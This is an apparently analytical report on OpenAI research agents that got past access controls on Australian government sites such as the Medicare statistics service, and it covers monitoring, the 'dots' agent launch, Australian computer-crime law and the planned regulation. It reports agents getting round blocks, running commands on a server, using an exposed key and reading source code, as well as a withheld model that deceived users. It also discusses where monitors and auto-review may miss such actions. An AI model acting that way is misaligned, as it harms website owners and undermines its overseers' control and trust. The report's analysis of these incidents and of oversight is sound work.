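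Agents trained on cached content are less prepared for the live websites they will later use, where sessions expire, forms reject dates in the wrong format, and pages change between visits. Agents learn to handle these problems by practising, and cached pages give them little chance to do so.

Statistics services are especially hard to store. A hypothetical service that lets visitors choose among 80 areas, 50 groups of medicines, 20 years and five age groups could produce 400,000 different tables. A developer who saves 2,000 of them has only 0.5 per cent, and an agent that requests any other table gets nothing, even though the live site would have produced it.

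The developer can avoid this problem by asking only questions that the saved pages answer. But then the agent rarely faces the situation that led to trouble in June, a question it cannot answer. It also meets no working access controls, so the developer can't train it to stop at them or test whether it does. An agent could keep its habit of getting around blocks throughout development and first show it when working for a customer.

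Training agents on imitation websites would solve part of this problem. A developer could build a fake statistics service with a login page, an exposed key and a missing table, then reward the agent for reporting that it could not get the figure. OpenAI has already used a mock social media site in training. But good imitations take work to build, and an agent that recognises one may behave better there than on a real site.

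OpenAI could train some agents on stored pages and others on the live web, then compare them on live research tasks to measure how much skill agents lose when they train on stored pages. The experiment would require the live access that OpenAI says it has blocked.

### Alerts and the power to stop a run

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the June activity and alerted staff, but it may have meant only the Medicare case. Smalley and Greig's quotation has "the Australian" in square brackets before "activity", which means the reporters added those words. A monitor should easily flag commands run on someone else's server, but requests sent with a credential that a public map gives to every visitor look much more like ordinary browsing. OpenAI also at first considered the case at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare too minor to disclose, and a monitor with the same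 standard would not have raised an alert.

Kwon told the joint committee that staff could now intervene immediately and stop training if a model used the internet in a way it shouldn't, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). In the Medicare case, a fast response might have stopped the agent from retrieving credentials or source code, but probably not from getting in, because an alert comes only after an agent has done something suspicious. More importantly, OpenAI would have known about the flaw in June, and Services Australia could have fixed it then.

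Pearlman and Xinhua both report that the new monitoring covers training, but Pearlman also reports that the Australian breaches happened during evaluation. If these accounts are exact, the new monitoring would not have covered the Medicare session. More likely, Kwon or the reporters used "training" loosely to mean everything OpenAI runs internally.

Staff also have to be willing to stop a run. After the alert of 27 June, the on-call staff let one continue. An automatic system would not depend on their judgement. OpenAI's letter to Congress mentioned "automated shutdown capabilities", but engineers were still developing them, and a month later Kwon was still describing a system in which people stopped runs. Every false alarm from an automatic system would interrupt an expensive run, so engineers would have an incentive to make it less sensitive.

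When asked whether an OpenAI model could breach water, gas or oil facilities, Kwon said "We don't know" and explained that it would depend on the company's security. This was an honest answer about the models' capabilities, but a model in a properly closed research environment could not reach a water company at all, however weak the company's defences. Kwon may have been thinking of agents that customers use, which the new research restrictions don't cover.

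The Australian incidents did not prompt all of these measures. Kwon told the committee that the Medicare access had led to the additional monitoring, but in the apology, as Smalley and Greig summarize it, OpenAI attributes the stronger safeguards to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had also told Congress about closer monitoring and tighter limits on internet access a week before it told any Australian agency about the incidents. Some of what it offered Australia as a response was therefore already under way, though the measures may be just as useful.

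Outsiders largely have to take the research safeguards on trust. According to Xinhua, the joint committee's early advice was for the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Such an expert could test whether an agent's connection to the live internet was closed.

### Earlier notice, the taskforce and the credits

Outsiders have been able to check only one of OpenAI's promises, which was to notify agencies promptly. In the New South Wales parks case, the company no longer relied on a public inbox, and its 48-hour review fell only slightly short of the immediate notice that Kwon later promised. But a single case is weak evidence, particularly one that OpenAI handled under national scrutiny.

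The expert taskforce's job is to learn from the incidents, so it would have made no difference in June. Stanciuc describes its members as local people who do not work for OpenAI. By the end of 2026, they are supposed to propose better rules for reporting such incidents and ways to keep government systems secure. As of early December, before that deadline, they had apparently published nothing.

The joint committee had meanwhile finished its report, and the government had announced that it would require AI companies to report hacks, as *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 10 November. The taskforce could still help with the details of such a rule, such as whether companies should report failed attempts. OpenAI's records would be very useful for that, if the company lets the experts see them. Outside experts may still depend on OpenAI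 for most of their information.

The credits come from a US$1 billion fund called Daybreak for Frontline Defenders. The fund subsidises work to protect essential services and had so far gone mainly to the United States, according to *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026), a report from the Australian news agency AAP. The credits presumably pay for the use of OpenAI's own models, so they would cost the company less than their face value. The reports of the promise don't mention an Australian share of the fund, so its size gives little idea of what Australia will receive.

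An AI model that searched the Medicare service for weaknesses before June might have found the flaw the agent used. It could also have found that the crime map's credential gave access to server logs. But Services Australia already had access to penetration testers, so it seems to have lacked a reason to check that page more than the means to do so. To use the credits, the agency might also have to show its source code to an OpenAI model, a few months after another had read some of it without permission.

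OpenAI also promised "dedicated support" for the affected agencies, The Straits Times reported. OpenAI could provide the most useful support at very little cost by giving each agency the complete record of what its agents did there, identifying every credential they retrieved and confirming that it has deleted its copies.

### Dots

OpenAI held DevDay in San Francisco on 29 September (30 September in eastern Australia) and announced more than 20 products. The main one was a personal agent called a dot. News of the launch appeared about 15 hours after AAP reported on the written apology and six days before Kwon appeared in Sydney.

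OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes dots as "always-on agents". A user gives a dot work by text message or through Slack or Microsoft Teams. Forlini reports that the dot then works on its own, using whatever apps the user has connected, and contacts the user only when something needs their attention. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel, budgeting and writing software among the tasks. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month.

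At first OpenAI offered dots to subscribers on its more expensive plans, including the $200-a-month Pro plan. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened them to people paying $20 a month, and that dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through connected accounts. Altman told reporters at DevDay to expect a product "for billions of people someday", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of an article in the technology newsletter Platformer.

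Platformer's Casey Newton tried a dot and found it highly capable. It turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule and drafted an email to a lawyer. It also helped complete a form for an insurance broker by finding the lease, checking budget documents and researching city websites. The website research closely resembles what OpenAI's agents were doing in June, when they searched government websites for a particular fact.

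Dots have to ask the user before taking sensitive actions. Forlini's examples are changing a password, permanently deleting data and installing software. Users can also set their own rules for what a dot may do and when it needs permission. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds that each dot has its own computer, which OpenAI calls a protected workspace, and that there is "a separate check before dots act".

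So by default, a dot can search, read and draft without asking. Forlini doesn't present her examples as a complete list, so purchases and emails to strangers may need approval.

### The timing of the launch

Some of the press was skeptical of the timing. The summary line of *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) is "Sure, seems safe." Scribner (2026) noted in *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference* that the launch came amid "intense scrutiny" of whether anyone can safely control increasingly autonomous systems. The day before the launch, OpenAI had announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model failed internal safety tests.

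Newsroom America's summary makes the fullest case against the launch, arguing that people must trust a company a great deal to let its personal agent access their messages, email and bank details, as users may do. OpenAI was asking for that trust during what the article calls a "seemingly never-ending series of disclosures" about its agents' misbehaviour in testing.

OpenAI probably launched dots on 29 September because of DevDay. One of Forlini's sources at OpenAI said the company had held back nearly all its major launches for two weeks so it could release them together at the conference. But OpenAI could have launched everything else that day and kept the agents for later. It had just withheld a more advanced model, so it could evidently change its plans when it thought the risk was high enough.

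In its defence, OpenAI stressed in the apology that the Medicare agent ran on an internal-only model without the full safeguards of public products, which implies that a product like dots is different. At DevDay, Altman and other executives also emphasised that dots would use GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says is much better aligned than the model it had withheld.

The second part is weak. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done, so being better aligned than that model is a modest achievement. It is also the wrong comparison for an Australian official, who would want to know how GPT-6 Astra compares with the model that entered the Medicare service. OpenAI has described that model only as experimental.

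### Whether the safeguards would stop a dot

The argument about product safeguards is stronger, and OpenAI's preliminary tests of its product set-up, which showed a hundredfold drop, give it some support. Even a much smaller reduction would be valuable.

How much it would reduce the number of incidents depends on how many people use the product. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a research agent tries to get past an access control in one task in 1,000, and that the product's safeguards lower this to one in 100,000. If customers gave their dots five million tasks a day, the dots would still make 50 attempts a day. Website owners would care about that total even if the average dot behaved well.

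Most of the published safeguards also seem designed to protect the user. OpenAI's safety document opens with a promise to protect "your information" and leave important decisions to the user. That is reasonable for a product that handles people's email, but the organisations affected in June were third parties, not OpenAI customers, whose websites contained something an agent was looking for.

Requiring approval for the three actions Forlini gives as examples would have made little difference in June. Nobody has reported that the agents changed a password, permanently deleted anything or installed software on the agencies' systems. A user could write a rule forbidding a dot to bypass access controls, but someone who only wants help with an insurance form is unlikely to think of it.

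The separate check could do much more. If it works like auto-review, OpenAI's system in which a second model examines risky steps, it might well stop a dot from sending commands to a stranger's server. Cases in which nothing looks like an attack are harder. A check based on whether an action serves the user's request could easily approve the use of an exposed key, since the key would help to answer the question.

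Aviv Nahum of Above Security told Smalley and Greig that a system should not be responsible for containing itself, and called for independent enforcement. Nahum has a commercial interest in security, but the principle is old. A separate check only partly satisfies this principle if the checking model comes from the same developer as the model it checks and was trained in similar ways.

A dot cannot book a flight using stored pages, so OpenAI has to rely on the model's behaviour and on these checks.

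The launch reports and OpenAI's safety document all date from 29 September, so they cannot show how well the safeguards have worked since. Even if no problems had come to light by early December, that would have been weak evidence that the safeguards worked, because dots had been on sale for 67 days and OpenAI had taken 54 days to notice the Medicare access in its own research records. OpenAI's review of past runs does not cover customers' agents. Website owners may also find it hard to tell a dot's visit from other automated traffic.

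Altman hinted at DevDay that OpenAI was working on a safety platform for agents, similar to one the chip maker Nvidia had just launched, Scribner reported. Dots went on sale before OpenAI's platform was released.

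## Whether the access broke Australian law

A person who knowingly did what OpenAI says its agent did on the Medicare server would probably have committed a crime. Convicting OpenAI would be much harder. The offence that fits best requires intention and knowledge, and no public evidence shows that anyone at the company knew at the time what the agent was doing.

### The computer offences

The federal computer offences are in Part 10.7 of the Criminal Code. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Criminal Code Act 1995* (2026) lists seven, and four could conceivably cover an agent's visit to a government website.

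| Section | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 477.1 | Unauthorised access, modification of data or impairment of communications | Knows it is unauthorised and intends to commit or assist a serious offence | Same as for the serious offence |
| 477.2 | Unauthorised modification of data | Knows it is unauthorised and is reckless about impairing data or access to it | 10 years |
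| 477.3 | Unauthorised impairment of electronic communication | Knows it is unauthorised | 10 years |
| 478.1 | Unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data | Intends the access or modification and knows it is unauthorised | 2 years |

Section 478.1 is the closest fit. Section 477.1 covers breaking into a computer to commit another crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least five years in prison, and looking up spending on skin medicines isn't a crime. Section 477.3 covers conduct such as flooding a server with traffic.

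A charge under section 477.2 is a little more plausible. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the law firm Sparke Helmore, cites the section as one that could apply to AI incidents with an Australian link. The Code counts any addition to data as a modification, so the agent's test file on the Medicare server qualifies, and a prosecutor would not have to prove that it did any damage. But the offence requires somebody to have been reckless about impairing the data, meaning that they were aware of a substantial risk and took it without justification. Recklessness is hard to argue over one small file. According to Information Age, OpenAI also told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model had deleted data or established ongoing access.

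Section 478.1 depends on a few definitions, given here from the version in force in June (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026). Access to data includes displaying it, copying it and running a program. Access is unauthorised if the person is "not entitled to cause" it. An ulterior purpose alone does not make access unauthorised, so a company entitled to read public tables may do so to train a commercial product. Restricted data is data in a computer "to which access is restricted by an access control system".

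New South Wales (section 308H of the Crimes Act 1900) and Victoria (section 247G of the Crimes Act 1958) have very similar offences, each with a maximum sentence of two years. The defendant is usually someone who knew what they were looking at. For example, Criminal Defence Lawyers Australia discusses the New South Wales offence in connection with allegations involving a man on secondment to a bank and the bank's confidential customer records. The federal offence is not limited to federal computers, so it could also cover the state websites.

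### Medicare, Victoria and the institute

Services Australia invited the public to request tables, not to run commands, so the agent was almost certainly not authorised to access the program files. Whether those files were restricted data is less clear. The parliamentary committee report *Hackers, Fraudsters and Botnets* labels the section 478.1 offence "hacking password protected data", and the agent needed no password. If the site signed in every visitor as a guest, as Martin found in its archived code, the public tables were not restricted.

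The program files and settings are different, because the service did not offer them to guests. Servers normally have permissions that limit what a visitor's request can reach, and these still count as controls when they fail. A defence lawyer would reply that if the reporting page passed a stranger's instructions straight to the server, nothing was restricting access. There is good reason to doubt that a court would accept this, because it would give the least protection to the agencies with the worst security.

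The Victorian statistics were only survey totals, but they were more clearly restricted because the reporting system used a key to decide what to return. The agents' right to use the key depends mainly on whether the health agency published it on purpose. Even if it did not, a prosecutor would have to prove that a person knew the access was unauthorised. OpenAI's remark that it was "unclear" how much outsiders were supposed to reach could therefore help its defence, since someone unsure whether access is allowed doesn't know that it is unauthorised.

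Merely obtaining the key was probably not an offence. The Code punishes obtaining data for use in a computer crime only if the intended crime is one of the more serious ones, in sections 477.1 to 477.3.

OpenAI says its agents' attempts to bypass access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare all failed. Section 478.1 covers only access or modification that actually occurred, but the Code also makes it an offence to attempt a crime, with the same maximum penalty as the completed crime. Part 10.7 excludes attempts for some of its offences, but not for section 478.1. A person who sends attack commands to a server and gets nothing back can therefore be guilty of an attempt. If Deutscher is right that agents got past the institute's bot filters, the offence may have been completed.

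### Who intended or knew anything

An AI agent cannot be guilty of these offences. It "has no legal personality, so it cannot hold intent or knowledge at all", the lawyer Blaine Hattie of Sutton Laurence King Lawyers said in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). Hattie could not say whether anyone had committed an offence, but called AI agents "a poor fit" for such offences. A prosecutor would have to prove that whoever deployed the agent had the required intention and knowledge, which Hattie thought would be very difficult when the agent had done something its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

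Even if the Medicare agent wrote in its reasoning that it was breaking in, that would not count as knowledge in the legal sense. The reasoning would matter if an employee had read it and let the agent continue.

It is easier to attribute the conduct to people than to attribute the knowledge to them. Under the Code, a person causes unauthorised access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it. OpenAI's staff started the session, set the question and gave the agent an internet connection, which seems substantial enough. This rule helps a prosecutor because, as the Attorney-General's Department notes in *Division 12*, a company can commit most offences only through a human agent.

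Those employees started the session deliberately, but they also had to intend the access. The Code's definition of intention is slightly wider than the everyday one, since it includes being aware that a result will occur in the ordinary course of events. Internal messages in which researchers said they expected their agents to break into websites would be strong evidence of intention, but the publicly known evidence is much weaker. An internal team noticed in late May that some agents had found a way onto the internet. That arguably gave OpenAI reason to think its agents might misbehave elsewhere, but being aware that something might happen is at most recklessness.

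### Whether a company can be at fault when no employee is

The Code has unusually broad rules for companies. Section 12.3 attributes intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" an offence. The Attorney-General's Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*, part of a guide for practitioners, reproduces four ways of proving this:

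- the board carried out the conduct, or authorised or permitted the offence
- a senior manager did so, unless the company proves that it exercised due diligence to prevent it
- the company had a culture that directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach
- the company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance

A culture can be a "course of conduct or practice" in one part of a company. A prosecutor could argue that the training rewards behind the Hugging Face breach fit that description, but would first have to show that the Medicare agent was trained the same way.

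Professor Eric Colvin and the department disagree about whether a bad culture is enough when no individual had a guilty mind. Colvin argues that it is, because the fault can lie in the culture itself. The department reads the phrase "commission of the offence" as requiring that some human agent first acted with intention, knowledge or recklessness. It gives the example of a construction company with poor safety habits, whose crane driver kills a rigger. The company could be guilty of manslaughter through negligence, but if its culture alone could establish intention, it could be guilty of murder on the same facts.

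The wording of the Code favours the department's reading over Colvin's. The rule on corporate negligence, which the Attorney-General's Department reproduces in *12.4 Negligence*, expressly covers cases where "no individual employee, agent or officer" was at fault, and section 12.3 has no such words. Colvin's reading is still attractive in a case like this one, because large companies divide work so finely that no one may know enough to be guilty, and handing the work to an AI agent makes that more likely. The department's guide does not bind a court, so a judge could agree with Colvin, but a prosecutor who relied on that reading would be taking a considerable risk.

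Under section 12.3, a prosecutor cannot use the recklessness of directors or senior managers to prove a company's intention or knowledge. The department infers that a similar limit applies to corporate culture.

Negligence is not enough for any offence in Part 10.7, although it would suit the facts best. To decide whether a company was negligent, a court can assess its conduct as a whole, including any inadequate management, control or supervision.

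Australia's government knew about problems with these rules long before it had to consider AI agents. The then attorney-general, Christian Porter, requested a review of them because of their complexity and their "challenges as a mechanism for attributing corporate criminal liability" (Australian Law Reform Commission, 2020). State prosecutors would have even fewer ways to attribute fault to a company. New South Wales and Victoria have no equivalent culture rules for their computer offences, so a prosecutor would generally need to show that a director or senior officer had guilty knowledge.

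### Conduct overseas and the likely fine

OpenAI could not avoid prosecution merely because its agents ran abroad, if they did. Part 10.7 has extended geographical reach, and Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) explains that Australia can prosecute overseas conduct that results in harm within the country. The Medicare server belonged to an Australian agency, which should be a sufficient connection. However, if all the conduct took place in a foreign country and the defendant is a foreign company, the federal attorney-general, a member of a government that wants OpenAI's investment, would have to consent to the prosecution.

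Under federal sentencing rules, a company's maximum fine for a crime punishable by two years in prison is 600 penalty units, which came to A$198,000 per offence at the June rate. That would be trivial for OpenAI, which reportedly spends more each day searching its old records. A trial would matter more for the evidence, since prosecutors could seek the agent's logs and the staff messages that Parliament has not seen.

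### Privacy and critical infrastructure laws

Privacy law is largely irrelevant to the June access if the agents took no personal information. The Australian Government's *AI and Australian law* describes privacy laws as regulating the collection, use and disclosure of personal information, and a table of spending on medicines contains none. People have been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy since June 2025, but a claimant would have to show that their own privacy was invaded. This assessment would change if investigators found, for example, staff names in the logs that the New South Wales crime map returned.

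Even then, the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), might start with the Australian agency. After attackers accessed the personal information of customers of the health insurer Medibank, the regulator sued Medibank, alleging that it had failed to take reasonable steps to protect the information of 9.7 million people (OAIC, 2024).

The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 also fits the case poorly. It places duties on those who run essential assets such as power networks and major hospitals, including a duty to report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours of becoming aware of them. A public statistics website is unlikely to qualify as such an asset. If it did, Services Australia, not OpenAI, would have had to report the incident.

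Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind, quoted by White, complained that AI companies overlook rules that already bind them, and the computer offences are a good example. These offences applied to OpenAI in June and make no exception for research or for software that acts on its own. A company's legal risk under them also grows as it learns what its agents do. If OpenAI again gave similar agents hard questions and live internet access without effective safeguards, a prosecutor could argue much more strongly that its staff were aware of what would ordinarily follow.

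### Calls for prosecution and the police referral

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company" and that its officers should be accountable. His main reason was that OpenAI could easily have prevented the access by disconnecting its computers from the internet. That is a strong argument that the company was careless, but these offences require more than carelessness. An objection from Dana McKay, a computing academic at RMIT, that the models "are programmed to overcome obstacles" is more relevant to the legal question. OpenAI's position would be considerably worse if it knew that those obstacles would include other people's access controls.

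Other legal commentators see more scope for civil liability, which often does not require intention. The law firm Mallesons, in *Agentic AI*, expects organisations to be liable for their agents' acts "in many cases", under laws that include negligence. According to the summary site Ainauten, the law professor Jeannie Paterson argued about an earlier Australian incident that a company that deploys an agent can be responsible for foreseeable harm it did not intend. Services Australia might try to recover the cost of its investigation and repairs on this basis, but it would face questions about its own security, and Australian courts are cautious about negligence claims for purely financial loss.

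Albanese said in September that there would "obviously be legal consequences", and left the government taskforce to consider a law enforcement response. On 25 September, Martin described a referral to the Australian Federal Police as "potential". Services Australia would not comment on whether it would pursue the matter with law enforcement, and OpenAI did not answer when Information Age asked whether it expected to have broken any laws.

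There is no public sign that the referral went ahead. On 1 December, Information Age listed the consequences of the incident as the taskforce, a rapid review by government agencies and new momentum for AI legislation, but did not list a police investigation. No one has announced a decision not to prosecute, either. Federal prosecutors have no deadline for a section 478.1 charge, so they could still bring one. In New South Wales, police ordinarily have six months to lay charges for a summary offence such as section 308H, and that period ends in December for the crime map.

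## How Australian governments responded

The federal government investigated the June access, reviewed how its agencies had handled the news, and announced plans for an AI safety law. Of these three responses, the law could hurt OpenAI most, but the government had not introduced a bill by early December 2026.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Purpose | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government taskforce | Announced by 24 September | Investigate the access and consider a law enforcement response | No published findings |
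| Rapid review by federal agencies | 24 September to 10 November | Judge whether laws and procedures suit AI incidents | 18 recommendations, all accepted; full report withheld |
| Joint committee's early advice | Public on 13 October | Advise the prime minister ahead of the final report | Under consideration |
| AI safety law | Announced 10 November | Place six duties on leading AI companies and create a regulator | No bill |
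| Joint committee's final report | Reported 24 November | Recommend policy on AI in general | More than 40 recommendations, none yet law |

### The taskforce and the rapid review

The government taskforce, separate from the outside experts OpenAI promised, had to establish what the agents had done. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Another 'Rogue' Agent Incident* (2026) reported on 24 September that officials were investigating what data the Medicare agent had accessed and whether other systems were affected. The taskforce has apparently published nothing, so the public still relies mainly on OpenAI's account of the access.

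The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the rapid review of the government's own readiness and published its *Terms of Reference* on the day the news reached Australia. The *Terms of Reference* covers reporting requirements for AI incidents, how agencies share information and escalate problems, the duties of AI companies during an incident, whether existing offences and penalties are adequate, and the security of government networks.

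PM&C worked with Services Australia, the Australian Signals Directorate, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute. These agencies knew the events well, but they were reviewing their own conduct. Services Australia had taken five days to tell the directorate about OpenAI's email, and the coordinator and the institute had waited nine days. An outside reviewer would have had less reason to be lenient about these delays.

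The government released the recommendations on 10 November without the report, so outsiders can't check whether the agencies were lenient. According to Information Age, Albanese suggested that the report was withheld for national security reasons. National security is a good reason to withhold a list of weak servers, but not the whole assessment of how officials handled the notice. On 23 November the government tabled emails and text messages that contained much of the same information.

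Richard Marles nevertheless cited the unpublished report as proof of "really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". This may be true of defence and intelligence systems, but it is harder to reconcile with the published recommendations, which, according to EconoTimes, include stronger baseline defences and fewer government systems reachable from the internet.

Most of the recommendations are cautious. Recommendation 3 is that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour. But agencies responsible for national crisis plans have until the end of 2026 to report how AI could affect the hazards in those plans.

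Recommendation 4 concerns protections for AI developers and others who disclose incidents and near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The protections are modelled on Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what officials can do with information that a company volunteers about a cyber incident, so that fear of punishment doesn't discourage it from asking for help. They may be useful because they would encourage developers to report failed attempts like the ones at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. If they are carelessly drafted, though, a company could report a serious intrusion early to keep its own account of it out of court.

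### Old systems and the security inbox

The government had warned its agencies about AI and weak servers before it heard from OpenAI. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory*, the Department of Home Affairs' security advice for federal agencies, predicted a "vulnerability storm" as advanced AI increased the risks from known flaws, legacy systems and poor security habits. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the department recommended fixing neglected basics, and agencies did not need the most advanced AI models to protect themselves.

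The Medicare access supports this, if Kwon was right that it was "not super-sophisticated". But advice works only if each agency follows it. Jha (2026) points out in *What does the OpenAI Medicare hack reveal about Australia's cyber security?* that no single organisation secures every government website, and individual agencies manage the risks in their own systems. Jha also cites a 2025 review in which the national auditor found that Services Australia relied on "multiple ageing legacy" systems. That does not establish that the statistics service was one of them, and the service was upgraded in March 2025.

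A Home Affairs stocktake of legacy systems should help the government find other weak servers. Coverage of the November announcements includes no results from the stocktake and no mention of any change to the inbox that Services Australia was checking once a day in September. The agency could fix the delay in an afternoon by having the system alert the duty analyst whenever a message arrives.

State governments have announced less. In early October, New South Wales agencies were assessing the effect of the parks service case, and the published reports describe no new state law or inquiry in New South Wales or Victoria. The main reforms are federal, although three of the five agencies that OpenAI publicly named belong to the states.

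### The law planned for 2027

Australia's politicians had been discussing an AI law for two years. Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), from an earlier Senate inquiry, recommended dedicated legislation for high-risk uses of AI, explicitly including large language models. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response about 16 months later, on 1 April 2026, and compared AI to electricity and the internet as a general-purpose technology. By August the government was planning mandatory standards and a bill for early 2027.

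So OpenAI's agents did not create the plan, but they probably influenced its contents. On 10 November, Albanese announced a regulator and six duties for "frontier" AI companies, meaning the developers of the most advanced models. The companies would have to:

- maintain security controls during development as well as deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- notify the Australian government rapidly of incidents
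- allow independent evaluation of their models
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes

The government plans to make incident reporting mandatory, although its own review had recommended only that it consider doing so. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that ministers had not specified how large the penalties would be or set a date for the bill, and planned more consultation first. They also had not said how many hours or days firms would have to report incidents "rapidly".

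The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent evaluations. Prins Ralson, who heads the Australian Computer Society, asked where the qualified people would come from. The question matters because an institute that can't recruit people able to test these models would have to rely on the developers' own tests. The rapid review recommended that the institute consider what capacity it needs, which suggests the reviewers saw the same problem.

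The government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to prevent harm caused by models they develop. This would remove the need to prove knowledge or intent, the main obstacle to prosecuting OpenAI under current law. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

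Under such an offence, a court would ask whether OpenAI's precautions in June were reasonable. A prosecutor could point out that the company gave an experimental model live internet access without its usual safeguards. OpenAI could reply that retrieving spending totals is not "harm", which the published recommendation does not define. Bot Mutiny reports that Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the June access would have breached the proposed laws.

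### Parliament and the public

The joint committee published its early advice to Albanese in a letter on 13 October. Besides the proposals for independent experts and early access to models, it recommended more oversight of government systems, investment in Australian AI infrastructure and changes to copyright. Jo Briskey said the members had reached consensus on the letter, although some disagreed with the overall approach.

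David Pocock, an independent senator, complained that the prime minister's office had vetted the letter before the committee sent it. According to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026), the news agency AAP saw a marked-up copy in which a senior adviser had made several suggestions and written "fine" beside some of the content. Briskey and her co-chair, the Liberal senator Jonno Duniam, insisted that the committee was working independently.

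Pocock's complaint is serious because delays inside the government were also at issue, and a committee that clears its advice with the prime minister's office is badly placed to criticise them. Still, a committee that wants the government to adopt its ideas has good reason to find out what the government thinks of them. The report does not establish whether the committee adopted any of the adviser's suggestions, which would be the best measure of how much the vetting mattered.

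In its final report, the committee supported an AI safety regulator and noted that Albanese had already announced one. Dynamic Business reports that it also recommended payment for creators whose work trains AI models and a new parliamentary committee to monitor AI. Technology executives quoted in Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* called the recommendations a solid start, provided the government acts on them. Neither article mentions a finding about OpenAI's agents.

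The parties' positions on the planned law are only partly known. Labor has no majority in the Senate, so it will need votes from the Coalition, the Greens or other senators. The Coalition proposed the joint committee, and Duniam warned that Australia had little time to stop big technology companies or foreign powers from dictating its approach. That sounds more favourable to regulation than the Coalition was two years earlier, when McGrath and Reynolds called in *Dissenting report* for safeguards that would not infringe on AI's opportunities, but it does not commit the Coalition to voting for a regulator. Pocock's published criticism concerns the committee's independence, and the coverage of the November announcement does not record a position from the Greens.

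Voters were already uneasy about AI before the disclosure. In a JWS Research survey of August 2026, 44 per cent saw AI as a risk, 17 per cent saw it as an opportunity, 28 per cent were conflicted and 10 per cent were unsure, Pearlman reports. The survey was too early to measure any effect of the Medicare access on opinion, but it suggests that strict rules would have been popular anyway and that Albanese was taking little electoral risk by announcing them.

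### Fifteen days or 72 hours

The Australian plan sets no reporting deadline, the most important number it leaves out. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours.

OpenAI had documented the Medicare access by 12 August, Australian time. Counting from then gives these dates:

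| Deadline | Notice due | Time before OpenAI's actual email | Total time from access to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 15 August | 26 days | 57 days |
| 15 days | 27 August | 14 days | 69 days |
| None (what happened) | 10 September | – | 83 days |

If OpenAI's vaguer phrase "mid-August" means it understood the case only on the 15th, the first two dates would be three days later. Even the 72-hour deadline would have cut the total delay by less than a third, because OpenAI took 54 days to notice the access. The planned duty to maintain security controls during development could do more to shorten the time to detection, if the regulator interprets it to include monitoring.

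The shorter deadline would still be better for Australia, because Services Australia would have heard about the flaw 12 days sooner. If 72 hours is too short for a full investigation, a law can require a brief first notice and allow the details to follow. The government would also have to be ready to receive notices on weekends. In this case, 15 August was a Saturday, and in September a weekend passed after Services Australia found the email and before it started testing the flaw.

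All of these dates assume that the Medicare access would count as a reportable incident. Under California's law it almost certainly would not, because reading source code and spending totals does not fit any of the four kinds of critical safety incident that SB 53, as enacted, covers. Two involve death or bodily injury after a loss of control over a model or interference with its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

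The Medicare access falls outside California's law because of the harm threshold. The model's unreleased status would not exclude it, since California defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and a large enough model can qualify while still under development. New York also limits its reporting duty to critical safety incidents. If officials there read the term as California does, the Medicare access would fall outside that law too, and OpenAI could have sent the same email on the same day.

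Australia's plan could cover the case, but the published wording is ambiguous. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* lists security controls "across development and deployment" among the requirements. Ministers have said simply that the reporting duty applies to "incidents". The officials who wrote the review's terms of reference plainly had internal models in mind, since they described a "non-public OpenAI model". A bill should cover internal models explicitly, because a company could otherwise argue that an experiment inside its own research environment is not an incident until it hurts somebody.

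A British parliamentary committee has noticed the same problem. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, treats the lack of controls on internal deployment and training as a separate gap in British law from the lack of mandatory incident reporting. A country could require incident reporting and still have no controls on internal deployment and training.

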